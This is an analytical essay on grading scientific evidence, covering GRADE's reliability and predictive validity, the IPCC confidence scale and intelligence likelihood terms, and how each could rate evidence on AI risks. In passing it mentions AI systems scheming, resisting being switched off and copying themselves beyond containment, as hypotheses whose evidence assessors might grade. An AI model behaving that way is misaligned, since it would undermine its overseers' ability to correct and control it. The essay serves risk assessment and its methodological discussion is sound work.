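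GRADE applies most directly to a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies statistically, but Meader (2014) notes that raters can also use it for single studies and for syntheses without numbers. GRADE has extensions for other kinds of evidence. For the output of a model, such as a projected number of deaths, raters judge the certainty of the important inputs and the credibility of the model. For findings from interviews and observation, they use a related scheme, GRADE-CERQual. They start with a rating of high and consider the methodological limits of the studies, how well the finding fits the data, how rich the data are, and how relevant the studies' settings are to the question.

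### Do raters agree, and do the grades predict anything?

When Atkins and colleagues compared the older grading systems in 2004, nobody had checked whether two teams would grade the same evidence alike. Researchers have since tested this for GRADE several times.

The most favourable result comes from Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*. Ten students of research methods and fifteen members of the GRADE Working Group did two training exercises, then independently rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then by following the GRADE steps. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the GRADE steps raised the reliability for two raters from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. With three or four raters, reliability was between 0.74 and 0.84. Letting pairs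 of raters discuss the evidence and agree on a grade did not improve reliability.

The members' intuitive ratings were no more consistent than the students', so expertise without a procedure seems to have done little for consistency. But some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same evidence a second time. The figures also rise with the number of raters, roughly as they would if they measured the reliability of the raters' average. If they do, the reliability of a single rater would be only a little over 0.5.

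Hartling and colleagues found much less agreement when they used GRADE in three of their own reviews, covering 48, 66 and 75 studies. Two experienced reviewers independently graded the evidence in each review. For the overall grade, agreement beyond chance (kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.44 in the first review and 0.18 in the third. They could not calculate kappa for the second, but the reviewers gave the same grade in 58% of cases. Reviewers had trouble judging imprecision in all three reviews because nobody had fixed in advance how large an effect would matter. Some also thought that even one study was enough for a "low" rating and that "very low" meant there was no evidence at all. An organisation could quickly settle both points before rating begins.

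Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, tested whether estimates with higher grades are more likely to stay stable as trials are added. They took 50 bodies of evidence that had received a high grade in reviews by Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. From these they made 160 partial collections, each containing only the earlier trials from one body of evidence, such as the first four or the first six. Thirteen professional reviewers graded the collections, two to each, without seeing the final results. They counted an estimate as stable if it was close in size to the final one and its statistical significance did not change.

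In an earlier survey, producers and users of reviews had expected at least 86% of high-grade estimates to remain stable. In the test, Gartlehner and colleagues found that 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. Survey respondents had expected at most 33% of the lowest-grade estimates to be stable, but 54% were, even on the strictest definition. Only the moderate grade clearly matched expectations. If grades predicted stability well, a randomly chosen stable estimate would usually have a better grade than a randomly chosen unstable one. Counting ties as half, this happened in 56% to 58% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

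Gartlehner and colleagues conclude that many low grades are too strict. But their sample favours that conclusion because it included only topics that ended with strong evidence, leaving out those where weak early evidence did not hold up. Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, avoided this problem by comparing Cochrane reviews of any grade before and after updates made between 2016 and 2021. High-grade estimates were stable, but moderate ones might be as prone to change as those with lower grades. The boundary between high and the other grades therefore has better support than the boundaries below it. This is a problem for AI, where most findings would be graded below high.

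### What the steps mean for AI evidence

Someone assessing AI risks would have difficulty with the first step, framing the question. The sentence "AI can help novices develop biological weapons" has no comparison and no measurable outcome. A question fit for GRADE would be whether people without laboratory training complete a stand-in procedure more often with a particular model than with internet search alone. Many other AI findings concern what a system can do or how often something happens, rather than the effect of an intervention, so randomisation has no special advantage. GRADE's guidance on prognosis already allows for this by giving studies that follow groups of patients a starting rating of high.

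The starting levels in the table are suggestions, by analogy with medicine.

| Kind of evidence | Possible starting level | Main reasons to rate down |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | High for performance on the test | Test questions in the training data, single runs, tasks unlike real work |
| Randomised studies of AI assistance | High | Few participants, stand-in tasks, outdated models |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) | High that a failure is possible, low that it is rare | Limited time and skill, untried methods of attack |
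| Incident reports | Low for frequency or cause | Unreported cases, unknown number of uses, unclear cause |
| Developer self-reports | That of the underlying study | Selective reporting, no outside check |
| Theoretical argument | None of its own | Untested premises |

Benchmarks are the only kind of AI evidence on which a large review has tried GRADE. In *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of AI routing, the methods that decide which part of a model, which model or which agent handles a request. No standard tool existed for judging risk of bias in such papers, so they built one. They judged 38% of the comparisons to be at high risk. Only a quarter of the papers with experiments included repeated runs or another measure of variability. Of those that used pretrained language models, 95% did not address whether the models had seen the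 test questions in training. Most papers also measured improvement against a baseline that the researchers chose themselves.

Mai and colleagues graded eight main findings, rating one moderate, three low and four very low. The moderate grade went to a description of how routing systems work, and every comparison of how well they perform received low or very low. These grades seem about right given the flaws in the evidence, but the grading procedure is unclear. According to the methods section, performance comparisons start at low, but according to the caption to the table of grades, everything starts at high. A comparison with one serious flaw would be rated very low under the first rule and moderate under the second. Mai and colleagues measured agreement between reviewers on screening and on risk of bias, but for the final grades they report only that the authors confirmed them.

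Missing measures of variability are a wider problem. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, found that studies of fairness in AI hiring tools reported none for 75% of results. A rater can estimate part of the missing variability from the score and the number of questions. For example, a model that answers 80% of 200 questions correctly has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way from the choice of questions alone. Variation between runs would add to this, but only the researchers can supply that figure.

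Inconsistency needs a different adjustment. A rater who pooled the earlier and later studies of biological assistance that Bengio and colleagues describe would mark the whole body of evidence down for inconsistency because the results differ. But if the models improved between the studies, that explains the difference, and it would be better to grade the evidence on each generation of models separately.

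In red-teaming, one successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but a run of failed attacks is much weaker evidence that it works. If 300 attacks in a row fail, the true success rate could still be 1%, because at that rate about one in twenty runs of 300 attacks would contain no success. This calculation also treats the attacks as a random sample of future ones, whereas real attackers copy whatever works. Similarly, one incident report can show that a failure is possible, but even a thousand don't give a failure rate without the number of uses they came from.

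A self-report is a source, not a study design. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) warn in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers who set out to show that their system is safe may unintentionally test for dangerous abilities with tasks that are unlikely to reveal them. GRADE's third reason for rating up would justify extra trust in a company's report that its model is dangerous if all the plausible biases favored a finding of safety, as this one does. But a company can also have an interest in reporting danger.

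Theoretical arguments fit GRADE worst. In GRADE, expert opinion is an interpretation of evidence and has no starting level, and much the same is true of an argument that advanced AI would resist being switched off. Raters could adapt GRADE's extension for models by grading the evidence for each premise, such as how training shapes a system's goals, and then judging separately whether the conclusion follows.

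### Indirectness

Of the five reasons to rate down, indirectness affects AI evidence most, because every part of the question can differ from what researchers studied. The intervention is a particular model, which its developer may replace before the study appears, or change under the same name by adding tools or removing a safeguard. The participants are usually volunteers rather than determined criminals. The outcome is performance on a stand-in task, because letting people complete the real one would be unethical. The comparison can also become outdated, because "internet search alone" no longer describes what a novice would otherwise have once capable models are free to download.

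GRADE raters would record all this by lowering the rating one or two levels, which shows that the estimate is less trustworthy but not in which direction it is probably wrong. With AI, raters can often judge the direction too. If an old model gave people substantial help, a more capable successor could probably do the same, so the result still sets a minimum. If the old model gave no help, the result reveals little about the successor. The same gap between the model in the study and the model in use should therefore lower the rating of a reassuring finding more than that of an alarming one. This reasoning applies to a model's capabilities, but how much help the public can get from it also depends on safeguards, which may have become stronger.

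The gap between tests and deployment has no such reliable direction. A stand-in task may be easier than the real one because it leaves out the hardest step, or harder because volunteers give up sooner than people with a motive. For each of the four parts of the question, raters should write down how the study differs from the case of interest and which way the difference probably pushes the result, or note that they can't tell.

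We don't know how consistently people would make these judgements about AI, and the medical studies offer little guidance. Hartling's three pairs of reviewers judged directness only by whether the outcome was a substitute for the one of interest and whether the studies compared the treatments head to head. They didn't consider whether the findings would apply to other people and settings, which is most of the problem with AI. Two of the pairs agreed every time, but the third agreed in only 41% of cases.

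Evidence also becomes more indirect after someone has graded it. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, treat this as a basic property of evidence, which they call temporal validity. As an illustration, they let confidence shrink exponentially from its starting value, Conf₀, as time passes:

Conf(*t*) = Conf₀ · e^(−λ(*t* − *t*₀))

Here *t*₀ is the date of the original evidence and λ is the rate of decay, which they expect to be low for a simple, stable classifier and high for an agent in a changing market. They say that they did not derive the curve from data, and that real evidence often loses value in jumps, for instance when a model is retrained. They advise setting the date of the next review by how fast the evidence ages rather than by the calendar. For an AI assessment, it may be enough to list beside each grade the models studied and the event that would make the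 grade lapse.

An otherwise flawless randomised study falls from high to low if it has very serious indirectness, and to very low if its sample is also small. If nearly every finding in a report is rated very low, a minister can no longer use the grades to tell better evidence from worse. Publishing the judgement on each of the five reasons for marking down alongside the grade would preserve the difference, but it would make the table longer.

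### Proposals made for AI

Of the several schemes proposed for judging evidence about AI, two separate a conclusion from the support for it more simply than GRADE does. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates how well developers have built safeguards and other capabilities into an AI agent. Each capability gets a quality mark from 0 to 3 and a separate level for the kind of evidence behind that mark. A strong safeguard supported only by the developer's description gets 3 for quality but the low evidence level E1. Code or configuration earns E2, and higher levels generally require someone to run the system. The source of the supporting passages determines the evidence level, so judges don't have to choose it. This should remove one source of disagreement, but it also means that a careful document and a careless one count the same. Judges have tried the scheme, but some of its current rules were added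 too late for the trial.

Drawing on risk science, Wilson and colleagues propose rating the knowledge behind each estimate of uncertainty as strong, moderate or weak. The rating describes the information available to the assessors, so a careful assessment based on scarce data would still be rated weak. This could make an honest low rating easier to publish, since it would not be a criticism of the assessors. Wilson and colleagues tried the approach on one case, using existing data on AI screening of job applications. Their standard form for reporting the results, the AI Risk Report Card, still needs testing with its intended users.

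*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace the paths by which a system could cause harm, place the likelihood and severity of each in broad bands, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The method is available as a workbook. The written reasons may be more useful than the bands, because an outsider can challenge an assumption without redoing the assessment.

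Srivastava and Sah offer the least tested proposal. Besides temporal validity, they want evidence to have five other properties:

- people can observe the relevant outcomes
- researchers can separate the AI system's contribution from other causes
- operators can change the system or switch it off to test a claim
- outsiders can check the evidence
- stated confidence is well calibrated

In their example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both measure 94% accuracy. One randomised the model's introduction and kept records that outsiders can audit, while the other has only the accuracy figure, so only the first can defend its decision with confidence. They also propose a score for how well evidence supports a decision, but only as a concept, and they don't prescribe a way to calculate it. An assessor could use the list today as a set of questions, but not as a grade. By their standard,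 evidence that only the developer vouches for is not verifiable, which would exclude much of what AI assessments now cite.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett and colleagues calculated how much confidence was needed in each component of a hypothetical fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. Part of the argument was that a developer would detect a new kind of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the whole would be only about 70%.

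That result is a reason for caution about any theoretical argument with many steps, because the conclusion can be doubtful even when each premise is convincing. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the structure of the argument. They treated the components as independent, and several separate lines of support for the same claim could raise confidence instead of lowering it.

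They also measure how much the evidence changed someone's opinion, which GRADE's raters don't. One measure is P(*C*|*E*) − P(*C*), the probability of claim *C* given evidence *E* minus its probability without that evidence. If a developer was 90% sure that a model was harmless before testing it and 92% sure afterwards, the developer is confident in the claim, but the test contributed almost nothing to that confidence. A second test adds most when its result would be surprising if the claim were false.

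The weak point is the source of the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues gave 50 copies of a small OpenAI model expert roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and had them revise their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 questions that had already been resolved, the copies' probabilities were better calibrated than those of a human forecasting community. The copies then estimated the chance that each of eight objections to the safety case would hold. Their estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of the objections, and 19% for the eighth, that models would scheme. Repeating the exercise ten times changed the answers by only a few percentage points. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that its answers are right, because copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their mistakes.

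In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative view of numerical confidence methods and one had a positive view. Barrett and colleagues still recommend trying to quantify confidence, because it forces a team to find the weakest parts of its argument. They put more trust in people whose job is to attack the safety case, first inside the company and then outside it.

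## Rating confidence with the IPCC's scale

GRADE's raters set a starting level from a study's design, so a purely theoretical argument has none. That approach would not work for climate science, because researchers cannot run randomised trials on planets and much of what they know comes from physical theory, computer models and traces of ancient climates. The IPCC's confidence scale lets authors weigh any kind of evidence, including theory and expert judgement, and they separately judge how far the field agrees. That makes it attractive for AI risks, where the evidence is just as mixed. But authors get much less instruction than GRADE's raters on how to reach a rating.

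### The procedure

Under the 2010 guidance note by Mastrandrea and colleagues, authors first rate the evidence behind a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of high-quality work produce consistent results. Authors then rate agreement as low, medium or high. The note doesn't define agreement, but its drafters later explained that they meant consensus across the scientific community, not just within the author team. They also distinguished agreement from consistency, since studies can all give the same result and still be too poor to persuade anyone.

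These two judgements place the finding in one of nine cells. In the original grid, each cell contains two summary terms, such as "high agreement, limited evidence", but no confidence level. The shading darkens towards the corner where evidence is robust and agreement is high. The version below shows what authors should report for each cell, according to the note.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
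|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or a probability, if possible | Confidence or a probability, if possible | Confidence or a probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No instruction | No instruction | Confidence or a probability, if possible |
| **Low agreement** | The two summary terms only | No instruction | Confidence or a probability, if possible |

Authors who can't assign a confidence level report the summary terms instead, such as "robust evidence, medium agreement". Three of the nine cells have no instruction, including the middle one, where many findings presumably fall. The drafters later advised authors to assign confidence in those cells too whenever they could.

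Authors then choose one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence should increase with stronger evidence and wider agreement, but the note explicitly allows findings in the same cell to have different confidence levels. Authors should present findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and explain why they are presenting them.

Authors assign a likelihood last, and only if they have probabilities from statistics, model runs or a structured survey of experts. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%, with matching terms for improbable outcomes. If authors can give an exact range or a full distribution, they should use that instead of these terms. Where the evidence is overwhelming, they may state the finding as a fact, without qualifiers.

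### A finding from the Sixth Assessment Report

The IPCC kept this procedure for its Sixth Assessment Report. *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) reproduces the report's own examples of findings at each step. The most instructive is about equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. The best estimate is 3°C, and the likely range is 2.5°C to 4°C, with high confidence. The very likely range is 2°C (high confidence) to 5°C (medium confidence).

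The authors base this finding on "multiple lines of evidence", which is close to the note's description of robust evidence. Their high confidence suggests that they also saw high or nearly high agreement, so the finding probably belongs in the top right cell. Because they had numerical estimates, they could also express likelihood. They gave a range with at least a two in three chance of containing the true value, and a wider one with at least a nine in ten chance. They gave the upper end a lower confidence rating, evidently because they trusted the evidence there less. The published sentence doesn't include the summary terms for evidence and agreement, so a reader has to infer them, as here, or look for the chapter's traceable account.

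The authors gave a likelihood to a range whose upper end had only medium confidence, although the note normally reserves likelihoods for findings with high confidence. Its drafters later allowed such exceptions, provided that authors state the lower confidence level. The exception seems a good idea here because the upper end matters most to anyone planning for bad outcomes, and readers learn that it is less certain than the lower end.

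For other findings, the authors stopped earlier in the procedure. They wrote that past projections of global temperature broadly match what happened later, and rated this only as "limited evidence, high agreement". They reported low confidence in long-term trends in the frequency of tropical cyclones. They called it "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land, and gave no rating.

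To keep the Sixth Assessment consistent with the Fifth, the IPCC left its guidance unchanged for the first time in over twenty years. The 2010 note was still in use in September 2025, when work on the Seventh was under way. Al Khourdajie reports that the IPCC was then planning a workshop on assessment methods, but its focus was whether authors could use AI tools. IPCC reports cited about 60% of the indexed climate literature in the first assessment but only about 15% in the sixth, so authors now rate the evidence and agreement in a literature of which they cite only a small part. Al Khourdajie objected that the AI tools available in 2025 could not appraise the quality of a study or weigh conflicting results, which are the judgements the scale depends on.

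### How authors have used the scale

Katharine Mach, one of the note's drafters, and colleagues (2017) counted the rating terms in the summaries of the Fourth and Fifth Assessment Reports. The number of terms rose, authors increasingly preferred confidence to the other scales, and statements of low certainty became rarer in the summaries for policymakers. The working groups still used the terms differently, and the physical scientists used likelihood more than the others did.

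These trends continued in the three special reports of 2018 and 2019, on warming of 1.5°C, on land, and on the ocean and ice. Rating terms averaged 4.3 a page in the Fourth Assessment's summaries and about 11 in those of the two later special reports. Confidence levels made up 79% of the terms in the 1.5°C summary, 94% in the land summary and over 98% in the ocean and ice summary. Terms for evidence and agreement were still common in the chapters but almost disappeared from the summaries, and the 1.5°C summary had none. Likelihood terms remained mainly where physical scientists were writing. In the 1.5°C report, 71% of them came from a single chapter, which had 42% of the report's authors from the physical science group.

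So readers of the summaries see mostly one of the scheme's three vocabularies. They lose information as a result, because "medium confidence" can mean either that there are few studies and nobody disputes them, or that there are many studies and experts dispute what they show. A government might commission more research in the first case, but in the second it would want to hear both sides.

Lacombe and colleagues collected 8,094 sentences from the three main volumes of the Sixth Assessment that end with a confidence level, leaving out "very low confidence" because it hardly ever occurred. Three college-educated volunteers with no scientific background read 300 of the sentences without the ratings and guessed the level. They got 36% right, when answering "medium" every time would have scored 33%, and on average they rated the low-confidence sentences almost as highly as the medium ones. OpenAI's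 2023 model GPT-4 got 47% right, though some of the reports may have been in its training data. Three volunteers is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the ratings are worth printing because people can't tell from the wording of a finding how well supported it is.

Herrando-Pérez (2019) counted the confidence ratings in the physical science volume of the Fifth Assessment, found that the average was medium confidence, and described the tone as remarkably conservative. The average is hard to interpret because it depends on which findings the volume's authors chose to include. A volume with more sentences about unsettled details would have a lower average even if climate scientists knew just as much.

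For *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (2022), Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues surveyed experts working on the Sixth Assessment and its special reports in 2018. Many of the 346 who opened the survey skipped questions. Among physical scientists, 87% were familiar or very familiar with the guidance on confidence, and 81% followed it always or very frequently. Among social scientists, the figures were 64% and 53%. Only 16 physical scientists answered these questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap is consistent with the counts of terms.

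The experts also assigned confidence levels to seven of the nine cells, with more than 200 ratings for each. Confidence rose with both evidence and agreement, and somewhat more with evidence. Kause and colleagues suggest that this may be because the guidance covers judging evidence more fully than judging agreement. Under the note, authors should not assign confidence when agreement is low and evidence is limited, but only 12% declined to. Either the rest didn't know the rule or they found it natural to call such a finding "low confidence", as most outsiders probably would.

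Some experts doubted that the scale suits their subject. One asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" Another used only the summary terms, arguing that evidence and agreement can't be reduced to a single confidence level.

Kause and colleagues cite interviews about how the ratings are made, with twelve people who helped write the 2019 special reports and two members of the IPCC's governing bureau. Most supported the scheme, but the writers worked on the reports in evenings and at weekends, on top of their normal jobs, and some teams left the ratings until the text was nearly finished. When they moved findings from a chapter to its summary, they often merged two rated findings into a broader one with a single new rating. They also had to watch for accidental uses of "likely" in its ordinary sense, and missed some. Few of those interviewed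 had worked with the physical science group, which relies most on likelihood, so its authors may have different views.

### What critics object to

Critics often complain that the grid does not determine the confidence level. Medium evidence with high agreement can yield either medium or high confidence, so two careful teams may follow the rules and still rate the same literature differently. But if every cell had a fixed level, the confidence scale would only be a shorter way to state the summary terms.

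Most authors in those interviews still treated the grid as a conversion table. Two thought that the summary terms describe the literature, while a confidence level commits the authors to a view. But authors already take a view when they decide what counts as enough research, or as good research. A better reason to separate confidence from the summary terms is that a cell can't reflect everything relevant. For example, a result may follow from well-tested physics, which might justify high confidence despite few direct studies. This argument works only if authors write down such reasons in the traceable account. Mach and colleagues proposed replacing the confidence scale with five levels of "scientific understanding". A more modest suggestion is for each chapter team to agree on its own conversion rules at the start and print them, so that readers could at least see why two chapters differ.

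The philosopher Nicolas Wüthrich found two interpretations of the relation between confidence and likelihood in IPCC reports. In the first, authors use likelihood when they have numbers and confidence when they don't, and "very likely" and "very high confidence" express much the same trust in a finding. In the second, which he thought more common, likelihood is the output of a model or statistical analysis, and confidence is the authors' judgement of whether to believe that output. For example, the IPCC states that Arctic sea ice very likely decreased in every month of the year between 1979 and 2018. Under the first interpretation, the authors are at least 90% sure of this. Under the second, an analysis gave a probability of at least 90%, and the authors haven't yet said whether they believe it.

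Suppose a model gives a 95% chance that some quantity will stay within a range. An author thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is sound, and a 50% chance that the quantity will stay within the range if it isn't. Her overall probability is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, so she writes "likely" instead of "very likely". If she also adds "medium confidence" because of the same doubt, a reader may apply the discount again and arrive at 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.79. If she instead writes "very likely" and expects readers to allow for the model's weaknesses, they may assume that she already has, and the doubt is never counted.

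IPCC experts seem to mix confidence with likelihood. Kause and colleagues asked them what range of probabilities "likely" stood for. Half of the ranges fell within the official 66% to 100% when the term came with high confidence, but only 18% did when it came with medium confidence. With medium confidence, the experts gave wider ranges, closer to 50%. The scoring was strict, since a range that started at 60% counted as wrong even though the IPCC's guidance note allows for fuzzy boundaries. But it was equally strict for both confidence levels, so it doesn't explain why the ranges shifted.

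The philosopher Eric Winsberg interprets likelihood as a probability and confidence as the resilience of that probability, meaning how well it would hold up as more evidence came in. The fair coin and the coin of unknown bias differ in this resilience. Winsberg's interpretation is probably the most useful way to read the scale, though the note doesn't define confidence this way.

Mastrandrea and colleagues say that nobody should interpret confidence as a probability. But on the view of probability now dominant in many fields, a probability is a person's degree of belief, so the risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn see no reason why authors couldn't put a number on their confidence. The heads of the IPCC working groups removed the numbers from the confidence scale because the InterAcademy Council had told them to stop attaching subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. That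 is a fair reason for vague sentences, which can't have a meaningful probability, though removing the numbers didn't make those sentences any clearer. Aven and Renn seem to be right about sentences that events could prove false.

Another proposal ties confidence to the width of a range, so that authors could have high confidence that a probability lies between 50% and 100% but only medium confidence that it lies between 70% and 90%. This would make the two scales consistent, since a range is always at least as likely to contain the probability as any narrower range within it. The surveyed experts instead gave wider ranges when confidence was lower, but they were interpreting a fixed phrase rather than choosing a range to suit the evidence. The proposal would turn one finding into several, which may be too many for a summary.

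Critics also point to findings that never reach the summary. In the special report on the ocean and ice, low-certainty statements were fairly common in the chapters but nearly absent from the summary. The authors reply that space is short and that governments, which have to approve the text, can fairly ask why they should read about things the authors have little confidence in. Anyone could also produce low-confidence findings without limit. But a minister who reads only the summary sees few of the science's weak points, and may not learn that a risk she is worried about was assessed at all. Mastrandrea and colleagues urge authors to report improbable outcomes with severe effects, but good evidence for these is often the hardest to get, so their advice about low confidence can discourage authors from reporting them.

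### What would carry over to AI

An AI panel could use the scale for findings that it can't rate with GRADE. For example, the evidence on whether a capable system might resist being switched off consists of theory, laboratory demonstrations and perhaps a few incidents. The panel could rate all of this evidence together as long as it explained what each kind contributed.

AI risk assessments should also adopt the advice of Mastrandrea and colleagues to consider rating cause and effect separately when one finding depends on another. An author might have low confidence that future AI systems will pursue goals of their own, but high confidence that a system which did so, and could copy itself to other computers, would be hard to contain. If the author gave the whole chain a single rating, it would be low, and readers would not see that the second claim is well supported.

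The note's warning about wording applies to the shifting statements on biological weapons. Authors can phrase a finding to avoid false alarms, as in "no strong evidence that AI helps", or to avoid missing a danger, as in "we cannot rule out that it helps". With patchy evidence, a team might have low confidence that AI helps and equally low confidence that it doesn't. The team should choose which of the two statements to rate before assigning a confidence level, because its ratings won't be comparable if it switches between editions.

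Agreement is the weakest part of the scale when it is applied to AI. The literature is young, so many findings would have limited evidence and their ratings would depend mostly on agreement. Authors who use the grid as a conversion table rate findings with limited evidence and high agreement as medium confidence. That may be reasonable in climate science if the agreement comes from well-understood physics, but AI researchers may agree because they have read the same few preprints, tested the same models or worked for the same companies.

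A simple formula shows how much shared sources matter. If *n* equally precise studies have errors with a correlation of *ρ* between any two, their average is only as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent studies. With a correlation of 0.5, ten studies are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of further studies could bring the total to two. Nobody knows the correlation for AI studies, and it surely varies by topic. But ten papers that run the same benchmark on the same two models could easily be close to this case, and a team that counted them as ten would call the evidence robust.

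A panel could deal with this by counting lines of evidence instead of papers. Two studies would count as separate lines only if different people collected the data and the studies used different models or tests. A developer's results on its own model, which outsiders often can't repeat, would count as one line however many papers the developer published. The asterisks in the International AI Safety Report already provide part of the information needed. The panel could also refuse to call evidence robust unless at least one line came from outside the companies. This rule would occasionally be unfair to excellent company research, but it would give outside groups a reason to repeat that research.

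Preprints are less of a problem than they look, because the scale gives no automatic credit for peer review and authors have to judge the quality of each study anyway. Judging quality takes time, which IPCC authors lacked even in assessment cycles of five to seven years. The last two editions of the International AI Safety Report came out about a year apart. A team on that schedule would have to rate findings as it drafted them, and someone outside the team should check the confidence terms.

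Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups anchor on the ratings in previous versions of an assessment. AI models are replaced quickly, so last year's rating may concern models that hardly anyone still uses. Authors would do better to rate the evidence afresh before they look up the old rating.

The scheme has no good way to handle confidential evidence, because outsiders cannot follow a traceable account that relies on it. A panel that had seen withheld material, as METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's report, could publish two ratings, one for the public evidence and one for everything its members had seen. If the two differed, readers could see whether the unpublished material had raised or lowered the rating.

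The IPCC's treatment of low confidence would need the most change for an AI risk panel. The IPCC reserves low-confidence ratings for areas of major concern, but almost every topic the panel covers would be one. If the panel also kept low-confidence findings out of its summary, as IPCC authors tend to do, the summary would tell ministers about scams and test scores, while loss of control would appear only in the chapters.

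## Stating likelihood in words and in numbers

A panel that borrowed the IPCC's confidence scale would still have to decide whether to state likelihood in words, numbers or both, and define any words it used. The best-known official definitions differ, so a minister who has learned what "likely" means from climate reports will misread it in her intelligence briefings. Experiments also show that many readers misinterpret the words even when they can look up the definitions.

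### One word, different ranges

The table compares the likelihood scale of Mastrandrea and colleagues with two from intelligence work. The American scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The British scale, called the Probability Yardstick, comes from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Most of the Yardstick's limits are approximate.

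| IPCC | United States (ICD 203) | United Kingdom (yardstick) |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% |
| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely, probable: 55–75% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% |
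| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to 5% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on both the American and British intelligence scales. An IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not" or use the supplementary term "more likely than not", which covers everything above 50%. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst and a "realistic possibility" to a British one.

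The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so everything that is "very likely" is "likely" too. This suits authors who can only set a lower limit on a probability, but it differs from ordinary usage, where calling something "likely" usually implies that the speaker was not prepared to say "very likely".

The ranges in the British yardstick have gaps between them. An analyst who rounds to the nearest 5% can find a term for every figure except 50%. Perhaps the drafters wanted to make analysts say whether an event is more likely to happen or not to happen.

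The bottom row matters most for AI risks. Few ministers who read that there was "almost no chance" of a catastrophe would guess that this can mean 1 in 20. The British "remote chance" covers both 1 in 25 and 1 in a million. Only the IPCC has a separate term for probabilities below 1%, but that term doesn't distinguish 1 in 200 from 1 in a million.

The agencies also differ on whether to state likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. ODNI forbids analysts to do this because readers may confuse the two. IPCC authors do it often, as in their finding on climate sensitivity. ODNI's rule looks safer, since IPCC experts gave "likely" a lower and wider range when it was paired with medium confidence.

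British analysts are also supposed to avoid sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgement without stating it. AI assessments contain many such sentences. In the CIA survey of verbal probabilities, analysts most often put "may" at 50%. The United Nations panel presumably didn't mean a 50% chance when it wrote that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

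### What readers take the words to mean

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested the IPCC's terms on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and used a slider to show the probability they thought the report's authors intended, as well as the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant. One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The remaining volunteers saw a numerical range beside each term, either the official range or a narrower one inside it.

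When the text gave no numbers, readers interpreted the extreme terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. Their median estimate for "very likely" was 86%, although the IPCC defines the term as at least 90%, and a quarter of them put it below 70%. Their median for "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely" and far above the IPCC's maximum of 10%.

Giving readers the table of definitions hardly helped. Only 6% of those who had it gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely within the official range, compared with 3% of those who didn't. Putting numbers beside the words helped more. The share of best estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%, and the median estimate for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, which was still too high.

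The results for the negative terms may understate how well readers understand them. To get enough sentences, Budescu and colleagues rewrote four, including one that said heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. Anyone who lost track of the two negatives would have given a high number. The extreme terms are also at the ends of the scale, so readers who miss the official range for "very likely" can only guess too low, though this doesn't explain why more than half of them missed it.

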